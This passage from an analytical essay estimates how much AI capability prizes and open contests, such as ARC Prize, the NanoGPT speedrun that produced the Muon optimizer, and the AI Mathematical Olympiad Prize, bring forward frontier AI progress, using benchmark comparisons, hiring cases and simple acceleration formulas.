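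Still, the improvement may not have been general. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's gain to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public, so it could have trained on similar games. Guanghan Ning found a much smaller gain on Witness, his private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 roughly tied with two other models there, and it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on a particular type of game, but he couldn't tell what data Anthropic had used.

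One person's private test is weak evidence, and Opus 5 did improve on it. The most likely explanation is a mix of general improvement and practice on the format. If Anthropic or OpenAI built practice games because of ARC, then ARC redirected some of a frontier laboratory's effort, which is what the attention channel requires. But laboratories already spend heavily on practice environments, and a few puzzle games may have replaced other environments that would have taught much the same skills.

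### FrontierMath, a benchmark with no known purse

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is a useful comparison because there seems to have been no prize for solving it, although Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write the problems. According to QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, the best model scored about 5% on Tier 4, the hardest part, when it appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%.

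| Benchmark | Purse for solvers | Launch | Best laboratory score at launch | Later score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Yes | March 2025 | Single digits | 90.4% by July 2026 | 16 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | None known | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% in September 2026 | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% in September 2026 | 5 |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose about twice as fast as scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 in points per month. The prize may have contributed, but ARC-AGI-3 also came out eight months later, when models were already better and improving from a higher level. ARC-AGI-2 is a fairer comparison because it came out only four months before Tier 4. Laboratories took about as long to get close to the top score on each, although ARC-AGI-2 had a prize and Tier 4 apparently did not. The simplest explanation is that general improvements in the models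 raised all three scores and that the prize money made no large difference.

That reading could easily be wrong, because the benchmarks differ in much more than prize money. FrontierMath counts correct answers, while ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the square of the number of moves. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, switching only the harness changes its score on the games from 62.7% to 98.6%. The FrontierMath figures also come from different sets of problems. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of its problems, and the revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, down from 50. The early 5% score may be low partly because of faulty problems, since a right answer earns no credit when the answer key is wrong.

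FrontierMath isn't a good example of a neglected benchmark either. OpenAI, which eventually did best on it, paid for its creation and had access to many of the problems, so it had a special interest in the benchmark from the start. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize also offered prize money in mathematics. If laboratories care more about mathematics than about puzzle games, the prize money could have given ARC a real boost that only brought it level with FrontierMath. Comparing two benchmarks can't rule this out, and comparing more wouldn't either if sponsors attach prizes to problems they already expect people to care about.

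A sponsor could learn more by borrowing from the Victorian farm shows, where a fixed rotation decided which machines could win a prize each year. It could prepare a dozen benchmarks of similar difficulty, publish them on the same day, and choose by lottery which six carry a prize. Comparing the laboratories' scores on the two groups over the next two years would give a much better estimate of the effect of the prize money. This would probably cost less in prizes than ARC has already advertised, though someone would first have to build twelve good benchmarks.

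## Do methods and people from open contests reach the frontier laboratories?

Even a low-scoring contest entry can matter to a laboratory, because it might contain a method the laboratory can use or lead a recruiter to its author. These effects are easier to trace than attention, because papers and job moves have dates. The clearest example comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open race to train a small language model as fast as possible. It has no prize money, so it isn't a capability prize.

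Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, started the race in 2024 from training code by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, by the developer BlinkDL, preserves the rules and records as they stood that November. Entrants train a model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its prediction error on unseen text falls to 3.28. They can change almost anything except the training text. Instead of money, Jordan offered to publicise new records, so that whoever set one could "vacuum up all the clout".

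Karpathy's code took 45 minutes. By June 2024 a more modern design and better settings had cut that to 31.4 minutes. On 4 October Jordan reached 24.9 minutes by replacing the optimizer with a new one called Muon.

### How Muon works

An optimizer is the rule that changes a model's parameters after each batch of training text. The computer first calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to reduce the error. The optimizer then sets how far each parameter moves.

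AdamW, long the standard choice for large language models, treats every parameter separately:

w ← w − η · m / √v

Here w is one parameter, η is the step size, m is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. Dividing by √v stops parameters with large gradients from moving much further than the rest. AdamW also shrinks each parameter slightly at every step, which researchers call weight decay.

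Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables, or matrices, and Muon updates each matrix as a whole:

M ← 0.95 · M + G

W ← W − η · UVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ

G is the matrix of new gradients and M accumulates the recent ones. The last equation splits M into separate directions of change, with the strength of each in Σ. A few directions usually dominate. Muon drops Σ, so directions with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 all end up with a strength of about 1. Jordan guessed that the weak directions matter for learning and that other optimizers neglect them.

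Splitting a matrix exactly would be far too slow. Muon gets close to UVᵀ by repeating one calculation five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each pass pushes the strengths towards 1 using only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly. Jordan chose a, b and c to make the weakest directions grow as fast as possible. This leaves the final strengths a little uneven, but he found that the unevenness did no harm.

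### From a small race to very large models

Jordan didn't know whether his optimizer, Muon, would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters. Less than five months after the first Muon record, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a partial answer in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). The researchers reported that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models for longer. Some parameters grew too large, so they added weight decay. They also found that the size of Muon's steps depended on the shape of each matrix, and corrected for this.

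With these changes, Liu and colleagues estimated that Muon needed about 52% as much computing as AdamW to reach the same error. They then used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word).

In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that it had also trained with Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the training run a stability record for models of that size, because it went through 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) reports that Muon was also used for most of the parameters in the Chinese models GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and in Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab. PyTorch, the most popular free software for training neural networks, now includes Muon and lets users choose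 between Jordan's step sizes and Moonshot's.

Muon went from a hobby race to a trillion-parameter model in about nine months. Whether it reached the frontier depends on how strictly we define the term. Moonshot, Z.ai (which makes GLM) and DeepSeek are serious laboratories, but their models have generally trailed the best from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those three companies don't publish which optimizer they use. Apte writes that frontier training is shifting to Muon, but his evidence comes from companies that disclose their methods.

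### How good is the 52% figure?

Sceptics of a new optimizer usually ask whether its inventor tuned AdamW properly. Jordan thought the research literature was full of optimizers that had beaten AdamW only because AdamW was badly tuned, and a speedrunner who writes as varunneal quotes Jordan as saying "I only trust speedruns". In a speedrun, competitors have a reason to tune AdamW well. A step of Muon takes longer than a step of AdamW, so anyone who could make AdamW learn as much per step could have set a record by switching back. Seven people set the next twelve records, and none of them switched back.

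Liu and colleagues also searched for AdamW's best settings and gave Muon the same ones, which should favour AdamW if it favours either. But their estimate comes from models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training K2 took about 8,500 times as much computing as training the largest of them.

Their own equations give some reason to expect a smaller saving at that scale. With C as the amount of computing, they fitted:

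error with Muon = 2.506 · C^(−0.052)

error with AdamW = 2.608 · C^(−0.054)

AdamW's error falls slightly faster than Muon's as C grows, so Muon's advantage slowly shrinks. If we extend the two curves to K2's scale, Muon needs about 74% of AdamW's compute instead of 52%. This is a very long extrapolation from rounded numbers, and rounding alone could put the figure anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

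Moonshot also compared the optimizers on a larger model by training a second copy of Moonlight with AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon copy solved 37.2% of the problems in a programming test, against 29.3% for the AdamW copy, and it also did better at mathematics. Their scores on a general knowledge test were almost identical (60.4% and 60.2%), and the AdamW copy scored higher on one reasoning test. This is good evidence that Muon helps, but it is hard to tell from test scores how much computing it saves.

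Later work has mostly confirmed Muon's advantage over AdamW. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared the optimizers on models with 30 and 72 billion parameters and found that Muon consistently matched or beat AdamW. Unlike AdamW, Muon also kept improving with larger batches of text. Large batches let a company spread training over more chips, so Muon might shorten training even where it saves little computation.

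Muon may not be the best optimizer for the largest models, which train on a very large amount of text relative to their number of parameters. According to a summary of *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, two rival optimizers, Kron and SOAP, did better than Muon when this ratio was high.

Muon also requires extra calculations, which Jordan estimated would add 0.5% to the computing needed for a model as large as Meta's Llama 3 405B. *Dion* (2025) disputed this estimate because the distributed version that Moonshot had released repeats some of the same calculations on many chips. *Dion3* (2026) attributes part of Moonshot's success to luck. Older training software happened to store data in a way that suited Muon, and Moonshot's models consist mostly of small matrices, which limits the extra computing.

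Apte later improved Muon by reducing weight decay as the step size fell, and needed up to 29% fewer steps to reach the same error, with otherwise identical settings for both versions. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, repeated the comparison on much smaller models. The new version cut the computing by a factor of 1.52 with shared settings, but only 1.03 once Xin had tuned both. This doesn't compare Muon with AdamW, but it's a good reason to treat a large saving as an upper limit until somebody else has tuned the baseline.

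### How long would Muon have taken without the race?

Several people were already close to inventing Muon. In 2018, Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer published Shampoo, an optimizer that, like Muon, treats each matrix as a whole. Without its memory of past gradients, Shampoo is almost the same as Muon, as Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed out in 2024. They also suggested the repeated multiplication that makes Muon fast, and Bernstein sent Jordan their draft. In September 2024, weeks before the first Muon record, another group published SOAP, which combines Shampoo with Adam, the older version of AdamW.

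Companies were interested too. Google researchers published a large-scale version of Shampoo in 2020, and in August 2024 a version written mainly at Meta won one track of AlgoPerf, a contest for faster training methods that did offer a modest cash prize. Someone at one of these companies would probably have tried a form that needed less computation on a language model before long, and somebody may already have done so privately.

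However, good ideas in this area had gone unused for years. David Carlson and colleagues trained networks with a related method in 2015. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried a method even closer to Muon, but it averaged the gradients after evening out the directions, whereas Muon averages them before. They reported that it performed worse than a well-tuned older optimizer, and other researchers seem to have ignored it. The missing steps were small, but finding them took many quick experiments. Jordan had run experiments like these in another speedrun, which trains an image classifier in a few seconds.

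A fair guess is that the race let laboratories use Muon six months to two years earlier than they otherwise would have. The gain was probably smallest for companies with their own optimizer teams. Moonshot, which found a tested method and free code online, may have gained more.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The speedrun shows that a method can spread beyond an open contest, but not what prize money adds. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize paid its winners and required them to publish. In the first round, which ended in June 2024, the non-profit group Numina and researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts free AI models, solved 29 of the 50 problems. They trained a free DeepSeek model to write out its reasoning and check it with short Python programs. They released the model and about 860,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions.

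Others soon used Numina's data. The Allen Institute for AI included about 64,000 of Numina's solutions in the free training set Tülu 3, which Liu and colleagues used to test whether Muon also helps in the last stage of training. They found that Muon made little difference when another optimizer had done the earlier training. Researchers at Stanford and Hugging Face built small reasoning models partly from Numina's problems. In April 2025 Numina and Moonshot jointly released Kimina-Prover, a model that writes computer-checkable proofs, so winning probably helped Numina find a much richer partner.

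Numina's data probably did little for frontier laboratories. Numina collected most of the problems from public sources, such as school exams and olympiads, and a frontier laboratory can pay people to do the same. The release may have saved months of work for a university group without that budget.

In the second round, a team from Nvidia won in April 2025 with 34 problems out of 50. It released 540,000 problems, along with 3.2 million long solutions written by two free reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ. The winning model started from another Alibaba model. So the most important ingredient came to the contest from the laboratories. A third round opened that November, and many entrants used a free model from OpenAI.

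In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Neither laboratory had entered the prize contest, which requires an open model. The contest's organisers tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 50 problems from the second round, and it solved 47. The best single entry had solved 34 of those problems, although the entries from more than 2,000 teams had together solved 47 as well.

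In November 2025, DeepSeek released a free model that reached gold-medal level, again outside the contest. The prize could still help get a strong model to run on modest hardware, but there is no public evidence that it made the gold-medal results come sooner.

### Who gets hired?

Jordan joined OpenAI around the end of 2024, about two months after the first Muon record. Yuchen Jin, who paid for most of Muon's larger experiments, later said that the write-up got Jordan the job, and guessed that OpenAI was using Muon. Bernstein went to Thinking Machines Lab, the maker of Inkling. Their moves fit the idea that a contest can bring people and a method to a laboratory together, though Bernstein's work on the theory was public before the race made it famous.

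OpenAI has since run a contest to find recruits. In Parameter Golf, which ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026, entrants competed to build the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes and trains within ten minutes on eight H100 chips. OpenAI credited the NanoGPT speedrun as an inspiration. It offered entrants up to $1 million of computing instead of prize money, and planned to hire a small group of early-career researchers, including students and olympiad medallists. This costs little compared with the pay packages that laboratories offer established researchers.

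Most earlier contests of this kind ran on Kaggle, the website that also hosts the ARC Prize and the mathematics prize. The table covers six contestants, all successful and fairly well known.

| Contestant | Contest result | Next job | What else might have got them there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Salimans | Won a Kaggle contest on mapping dark matter, 2012 | OpenAI by 2016, where he co-wrote the first GPT paper | Papers with Diederik Kingma, a founding member of OpenAI |
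| Sander Dieleman | Won Kaggle contests on classifying galaxies and plankton, 2014–2015 | DeepMind, 2015 | A doctorate on neural networks |
| Keller Jordan | Introduced Muon in the NanoGPT speedrun, 2024 | OpenAI | Earlier papers on training neural networks |
| Jeremy Berman | Top scores on the unpaid ARC leaderboard | Reflection AI, a start-up that wants to build open frontier models | Unclear |
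| Ivan Sorokin | In the winning teams of the second mathematics round and ARC Prize 2025 | Stayed at Nvidia | Already worked there |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Early high score on ARC, 2024 | Stayed at Redwood Research, an AI safety group | Already worked there |

Dieleman and Salimans would surely have found research jobs without Kaggle. There is a better case that a contest mattered for Jordan, because he got both the method and the publicity from the race. Two of the six didn't move. Nvidia employs several of Kaggle's most successful contestants and pays them to compete, so some of the people at the top of a leaderboard were never available to recruit.

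When a contest leads directly to a job, the laboratory may not end up with more researchers. OpenAI has far more applicants than places. If it hires a Parameter Golf entrant instead of somebody it would have found through interviews, it gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. That difference could be large for one exceptional person, but it's likely to be small on average.

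The effect on AI research as a whole depends on what the recruit would have done otherwise. A doctoral student in machine learning would probably have gone to another laboratory. An olympiad medallist might have joined a trading firm, in which case hiring her adds someone to frontier research. Parameter Golf was aimed partly at such people, so it may add more research effort than a contest among professionals. Moving a researcher from open work into a laboratory can also slow everyone else down, since a future method like Muon may then stay secret.

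Contests have also produced companies. Matthew Zeiler founded Clarifai, which sells image recognition, in 2013 after his networks did well in that year's ImageNet challenge. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman's ARC team, MindsAI, joined Tufa Labs, which kept competing and won the first interim prize for the ARC games in 2026. Poetiq used its ARC scores to advertise its software and raised about $46 million in early 2026. Its founders had worked at Google DeepMind, so in that case people moved from a frontier laboratory to the contest. Chollet and Knoop founded their own research company, Ndea, in January 2025.

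None of these firms trains the most capable general models. They might still develop something a laboratory wants to buy or copy, and investors seem to think so. But this is a much weaker link to the frontier than DeepMind hiring a contest winner.

### How often does it happen?

The ARC contests of 2024 and 2025 drew 2,885 teams, and the first two mathematics rounds drew more than 3,000. The combined total of about 6,000 overstates the number of serious attempts, because some teams entered more than one contest and most were not trying to invent anything. No company has said that it used a method from any of these entries in a leading general model, so a sponsor can expect nearly all entries to have no visible effect on the laboratories.

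The speedrun has done better, partly because it lists only the entries that set records. BlinkDL's copy lists 11, including Karpathy's starting point. Three of them introduced or improved Muon. Most of the rest came from known ideas, better settings or faster software, and one came from upgrading PyTorch. By January 2025 the record had fallen to about three minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and it later fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned 19 of the improvements into tasks for AI agents. Muon is the only one of these improvements that the laboratories are known to have taken from the speedrun.

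Agents may also reduce the value of the other entries. When Prime Intellect, a company that builds open AI systems, set agents to work on the speedrun, the agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. If a laboratory can have agents do the tuning, it needs only the rare new ideas from a contest.

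Secrecy makes all these counts too low. We know about Muon because Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their training methods. Employees of the other laboratories read the same leaderboards and code, but they have no reason to announce what works. If outsiders hear about only one adoption in five, one visible case would imply about five real ones.

But secrecy can also make a contest look more influential than it was. If a laboratory had found its own version of Muon in 2023, it would have kept it secret, and everyone else would still date the idea to Jordan's record. OpenAI worked on reasoning models for many months before it released one. Laboratories may already have been using some of the methods they appear to have taken from contests.

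## How many days could one contest bring forward?

The effort that a $2 million prize adds is worth a few hours of frontier progress. A contest could do much more than that if it produced a method that the laboratories adopted. Nobody has measured how much sooner a contest gets such a method to them, but a rough estimate needs only three numbers:

- p, the chance that the contest yields a method the laboratories adopt
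- G, what the method is worth, in days of ordinary progress
- k, how many days earlier the laboratories get it because of the contest

A G of 30 means that a laboratory adopting the method makes a month of ordinary progress in one step.

### A lead that disappears

Suppose a contest produces a method with G = 30 on day 0, and somebody else would have found it on day 180. The method puts the laboratories 30 days ahead, so they reach a capability on day 70 that they would otherwise have reached on day 100.

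Now consider a capability that they would have reached on day 400 without the method. They reach it on day 370 with or without the contest, because without the contest they still pick up the method on day 180 and gain the same month.

The contest puts a method into use 180 days before people would otherwise have found it, but this lead is temporary. The gain shrinks to nothing for advances near the end of those 180 days. A capability that would arrive on day 200 without the method arrives on day 170 with the contest. With no contest, it arrives on day 180, when people find the method anyway, so the contest brings it forward by only 10 days.

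Most contests won't produce such a method, so the average has to include the failures:

expected gain inside the window ≈ p · G

expected gain after the window ≈ 0

With p = 5%, G = 30 and k = 180, advances inside the window arrive 1.5 days earlier on average, and later ones arrive when they would have anyway. That average reflects a 95% chance of no gain and a 5% chance of a 30-day gain. A contest can't bring an advance forward by more days than it brought the method forward, so if G is larger than k, the average gain is p · k.

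The 5% is a guess, and there have been too few contests to test it. No frontier laboratory is known to have adopted a method from the 2024 and 2025 ARC contests or the first two rounds of the mathematics prize. If p were 5%, there would be an 81% chance that no laboratory adopted a method from any of these four contests. If p were 20%, that chance would still be 41%, and the expected gain would be 6 days instead of 1.5.

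### What is a method worth?

Researchers often describe a new method by its compute multiplier, the number of times less computing a laboratory needs to reach the same result. Suppose software gets s times more efficient each year, while the computing used for the largest training runs grows c times. A method with multiplier m is then worth

G = 365 · ln(m) / ln(s · c)

With s = 3 and c = 5, a G of 30 requires a multiplier of about 1.25, which cuts the computing required by a fifth. A discovery of that size is unremarkable for a laboratory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, most around 1.2, some around 2, and a very few around 10.

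A method that halves the computing needed is a reasonable high case. Software progress alone, at three times a year, would take about 230 days to match it. But a laboratory with no new methods would still train on more computers next year. Software and computing together grow 15-fold a year, which is a doubling about every 93 days. The 93-day figure is better for estimating when the frontier reaches some capability. With p = 5%, it gives an expected gain of 4.7 days inside the window. The 230-day figure gives 9 days instead of 11.5, because the gain can't exceed k.

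Muon probably falls between the two cases. It would be worth about 88 days if it needs 52% as much computing as the older optimizer, and about 41 days if the figure at very large scale is closer to 74%.

### How fast is ordinary progress?

The growth rate of computing is better known than that of software. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. If software improves threefold a year, halving the computing needed would bring progress forward by 88 to 102 days across that interval.

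Estimates of software progress vary much more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six times a year from a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60 times. Anson Ho's literature review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found error bars from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess was 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he said it could easily change.

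The main problem is a lack of data, because companies rarely disclose how much compute a model took and benchmarks saturate too soon to show a long trend. One common approach is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. With so few models, a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless calculation from this pair would imply an improvement of 5¹² (about 244 million) times a year.

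The estimates also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* puts improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 at less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year, once the Transformer (the design behind modern language models) and its basic settings are in place. That excludes better training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the gains. The highest estimate, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measures how quickly cheaper models match a level already reached. Developers who are catching up can learn from a stronger model's outputs, so this rate is probably too high for the frontier.

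The table shows what a halving of compute is worth under five of these estimates. The 2024 and 2025 estimates are from studies led by Ho.

| Estimate of software progress | Rate per year | Value of a halving, software only | Value of a halving, with computing growing 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm only | 1.3× | 964 days | 135 days |
| Ho's 2024 study | 3× | 230 days | 93 days |
| Ho's 2025 study | 6× | 141 days | 74 days |
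| Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10× | 110 days | 65 days |
| MIRI, catch-up only | 60× | 62 days | 44 days |

The rates differ by a factor of 46, but the values in the last column differ only by a factor of 3. With p = 5%, the expected gain is between 2.2 and 6.8 days. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a more conservative estimate of total progress, about tenfold a year for computing and software together, which makes a halving worth 110 days. So the expected gain from a contest doesn't depend much on which estimate of software progress is right.

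The answer depends more on whether a multiplier measured in a contest holds in a laboratory. Improvements overlap, so their gains don't fully multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tested a set of later refinements to the Transformer. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the product of their separate gains was 3.5, but their combined gain was only 1.3. In the formula above, using the combined gain reduces the value of the whole set from 169 days to 35.

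The gain from an improvement can also grow or shrink as training runs get larger. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew from about 6 times in tiny training runs to 26 times in runs thirty times larger. But Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Contest entrants work at small scale, so a laboratory should expect some of their best results to work less well in its large training runs.

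### Why k matters most

The three unknowns affect the answer in different ways. Doubling p or G doubles the gain inside the window, provided that G stays below k. Changing k mostly changes how long the window lasts, and therefore how many advances benefit at all. One way to see this is to average the gain over every advance in the next ten years:

average gain over ten years ≈ p · G · k / 3,650

| k | Gain inside the window, G = 30 | Gain inside the window, G = 93 | Ten-year average, G = 30 | Ten-year average, G = 93 |
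|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.7 days | 0.7 days | 8 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 180 days | 1.5 days | 4.7 days | 1.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 2 years | 1.5 days | 4.7 days | 7 hours | 22 hours |

Plausible values of k range from a couple of weeks to a couple of years, which changes the ten-year average by a factor of about fifty. The values of G in the table of software estimates vary by a factor of three.

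There is good reason to think k is often short. If every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of 1.2 and sometimes of 2, several may be close to any given idea. Forethought adds that methods become easier to find as training runs grow, because the most important ones have larger effects at scale. It argues that even a badly built Transformer would be so much better than an LSTM on today's computers that researchers could hardly have missed it for long. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests the same was true of a mistake in how laboratories balanced model size against training text. Nobody corrected it until 2022, but it had done little harm until training runs became huge.

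Forethought's figures also suggest that new ideas account for less of the pace of AI progress than the usual estimates imply. Pre-training efficiency doubled about every 7 months as computing power grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months with a small, fixed amount of computing power. Much of the measured progress came from applying a few old ideas with more computing power.

On the other hand, researchers left methods close to Muon unused for years, and the guess for Muon itself was six months to two years. A contest probably has its largest k when the idea looks unpromising and takes few resources to test, since a laboratory has little reason to try such an idea. Unpromising ideas are also less likely to work, so a contest with a larger k may also have a lower p.

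### When AI systems do part of the research

The lead disappears only if being ahead for 180 days doesn't help the laboratories do research. That was a safe assumption when people wrote all the code. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes how current models help people produce code and training tasks for the next models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a related sign at OpenAI, where contributors to its coding agent, Codex, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. If a better model speeds up research, a month's lead produces some lasting gain.

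Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, offers a way to roughly estimate how much extra research changes the pace of AI progress. His model has a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times the capacity for automated research doubles when the total research done so far doubles. With fixed staff and computers, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Each 1% added to the total research changes the pace by (r − 1)%.

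At the growth rate Tadepalli uses for research staff, a 30-day lead equals about 7% more accumulated research. With his central estimate of r, 1.07, research is 0.5% faster during the lead. Over 180 days that adds 0.9 days, and with p = 5% the expected lasting gain is about an hour. If r is 2.21, the top of his 95% interval, the lasting gain is 15 days if the contest succeeds and about 18 hours on average. In about half of his simulations, r is below 1 and the lead produces no lasting gain.

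These lasting gains are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The formula assumes that AI has taken over most research, but in 2026 people still do much of it. The model also leaves out the computers needed for experiments and training, which could limit progress.

Faster research also shrinks the temporary lead. If the field moves twice as fast, a rival finds the method in 90 days instead of 180, and a method that was worth 30 days is worth only 15. The expected gain inside the window falls from 1.5 days to 0.75. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers would struggle to divide up their work and recombine the results, so rediscovery may not speed up quite that much.

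### When a contest slows the frontier down

A contest can also draw people into work that does not transfer. Suppose its teams put in 77,100 hours worth $7.7 million, as in the invented example used earlier for leverage. If all those hours would otherwise have been as useful as a laboratory's own research, and none of the contest work transfers, the frontier loses about two hours of progress a year, measured against $31 billion of research spending. The method gain would outweigh that loss inside the window if p were above about 0.3%.

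A larger loss could come from inside a laboratory. If a company with 2,000 researchers assigned 20 of them to a famous benchmark for three months, and nothing they learned helped its other models, it would lose 1% of its research for the quarter, or about 0.9 days of progress. This example is also invented, but the team wouldn't have to be very large for the loss to be comparable to the 1.5 days.

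The loss also lasts longer than the gain. The gain ends when rivals would have found the method anyway, but the research that the contest displaced remains undone. After that point, a contest that moved people to the wrong problem could leave the frontier slightly behind where it would have been. The group that would have found the method later slightly offsets this loss, because it is now free to work on something else.

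A contest could even make k negative by drawing away the one team that was about to find the method. This is probably rare, but a few unusual people seem to produce a large share of good ideas, and contests are designed to attract such people.

### Christiano on reinforcement learning from human feedback

The closest comparison is an argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a company trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF.

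In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. His estimate was small partly because he thought others would have done the work soon without him. He thought somebody would certainly have used RLHF once it mattered commercially, and he named John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as one person who would have.

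A commenter whom Christiano calls Oliver disagreed. He thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion of investment in AI and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. He also doubted that others would have done the work soon, because the only other lab to have set up RLHF was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. He said Schulman was partly motivated by safety too, so Schulman's work wasn't good evidence of what a purely commercial team would have done.

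Christiano replied that most of the excitement came from the free, simple chat window, and that the public would have noticed how good the models were by the release of GPT-4 anyway. When Oliver put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2–5%. He guessed that this would speed up AGI by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that the ChatGPT release sped up AGI by one to four weeks. Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI and saw some chance of a much larger effect on the race between companies.

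Oliver later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as further evidence. He believed, based on another writer's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he took its erratic behaviour as a sign that the alternatives weren't good enough for commercial use. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, and that training it to imitate highly rated answers would have worked much better. Nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so the example didn't settle how replaceable RLHF was.

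A team inside a leading laboratory worked on RLHF for years, and most of the industry adopted it. Few contest methods will do as well. If a contest had a 5% chance of an effect as large as Christiano claimed for his own work, the expected speedup would be about five hours. With Oliver's figure for the whole ChatGPT release, it would be three to six days. These results are in the same range as the estimates above, but they are also guesses, so they don't confirm those estimates.

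Oliver's figure is high because he counted money and competition as well as the method. A method's lead ends when others find it, but the data centres that investors have built remain. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also disputes the idea that speeding up AI matters little if others would soon do the same work, arguing that the harm is much greater than it appears. For a contest, this concern applies mainly if a result is spectacular enough to attract investors. The ARC results have mostly publicised models that companies had already built.

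### Replacing the guesses

Surveys of entrants would help separate the effort a contest adds from the effort it redirects. A sponsor could ask every team at registration how many hours it expects to spend and what it would otherwise do with them. The sponsor should also ask whether the team was already working on its main idea. Winners who are asked afterwards may give the contest too much credit. People are also bad at imagining what they would have done otherwise, so publication records and code histories would provide a check, especially if the survey also covered similar researchers who didn't enter.

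A sponsor could estimate k by asking forecasters, before announcing a prize, when some result will appear if the contest goes ahead and when it will appear if it doesn't. The difference between the two dates is their estimate of the acceleration. They might be a year wrong about both dates and still be roughly right about the difference. The sponsor can later compare the first date with what happened. The second date couldn't be tested for any single contest, but a lottery over several contests, like the one suggested earlier for benchmarks, could test it.

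Adoption records would be the most useful data and the hardest to get. A laboratory knows when it first tested a published method, whether it already had its own version, and how much computing the method saved in a large run. These facts bear directly on p, k and G. Companies won't publish the records while they are valuable, but might give them to an outside auditor who reports totals two years later.

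Even with good records, estimating p would take many contests. If p is 5%, twenty contests would produce one adoption on average, with a 36% chance of producing none. Tracking every published entry, including near misses, would give more information than counting successful contests.

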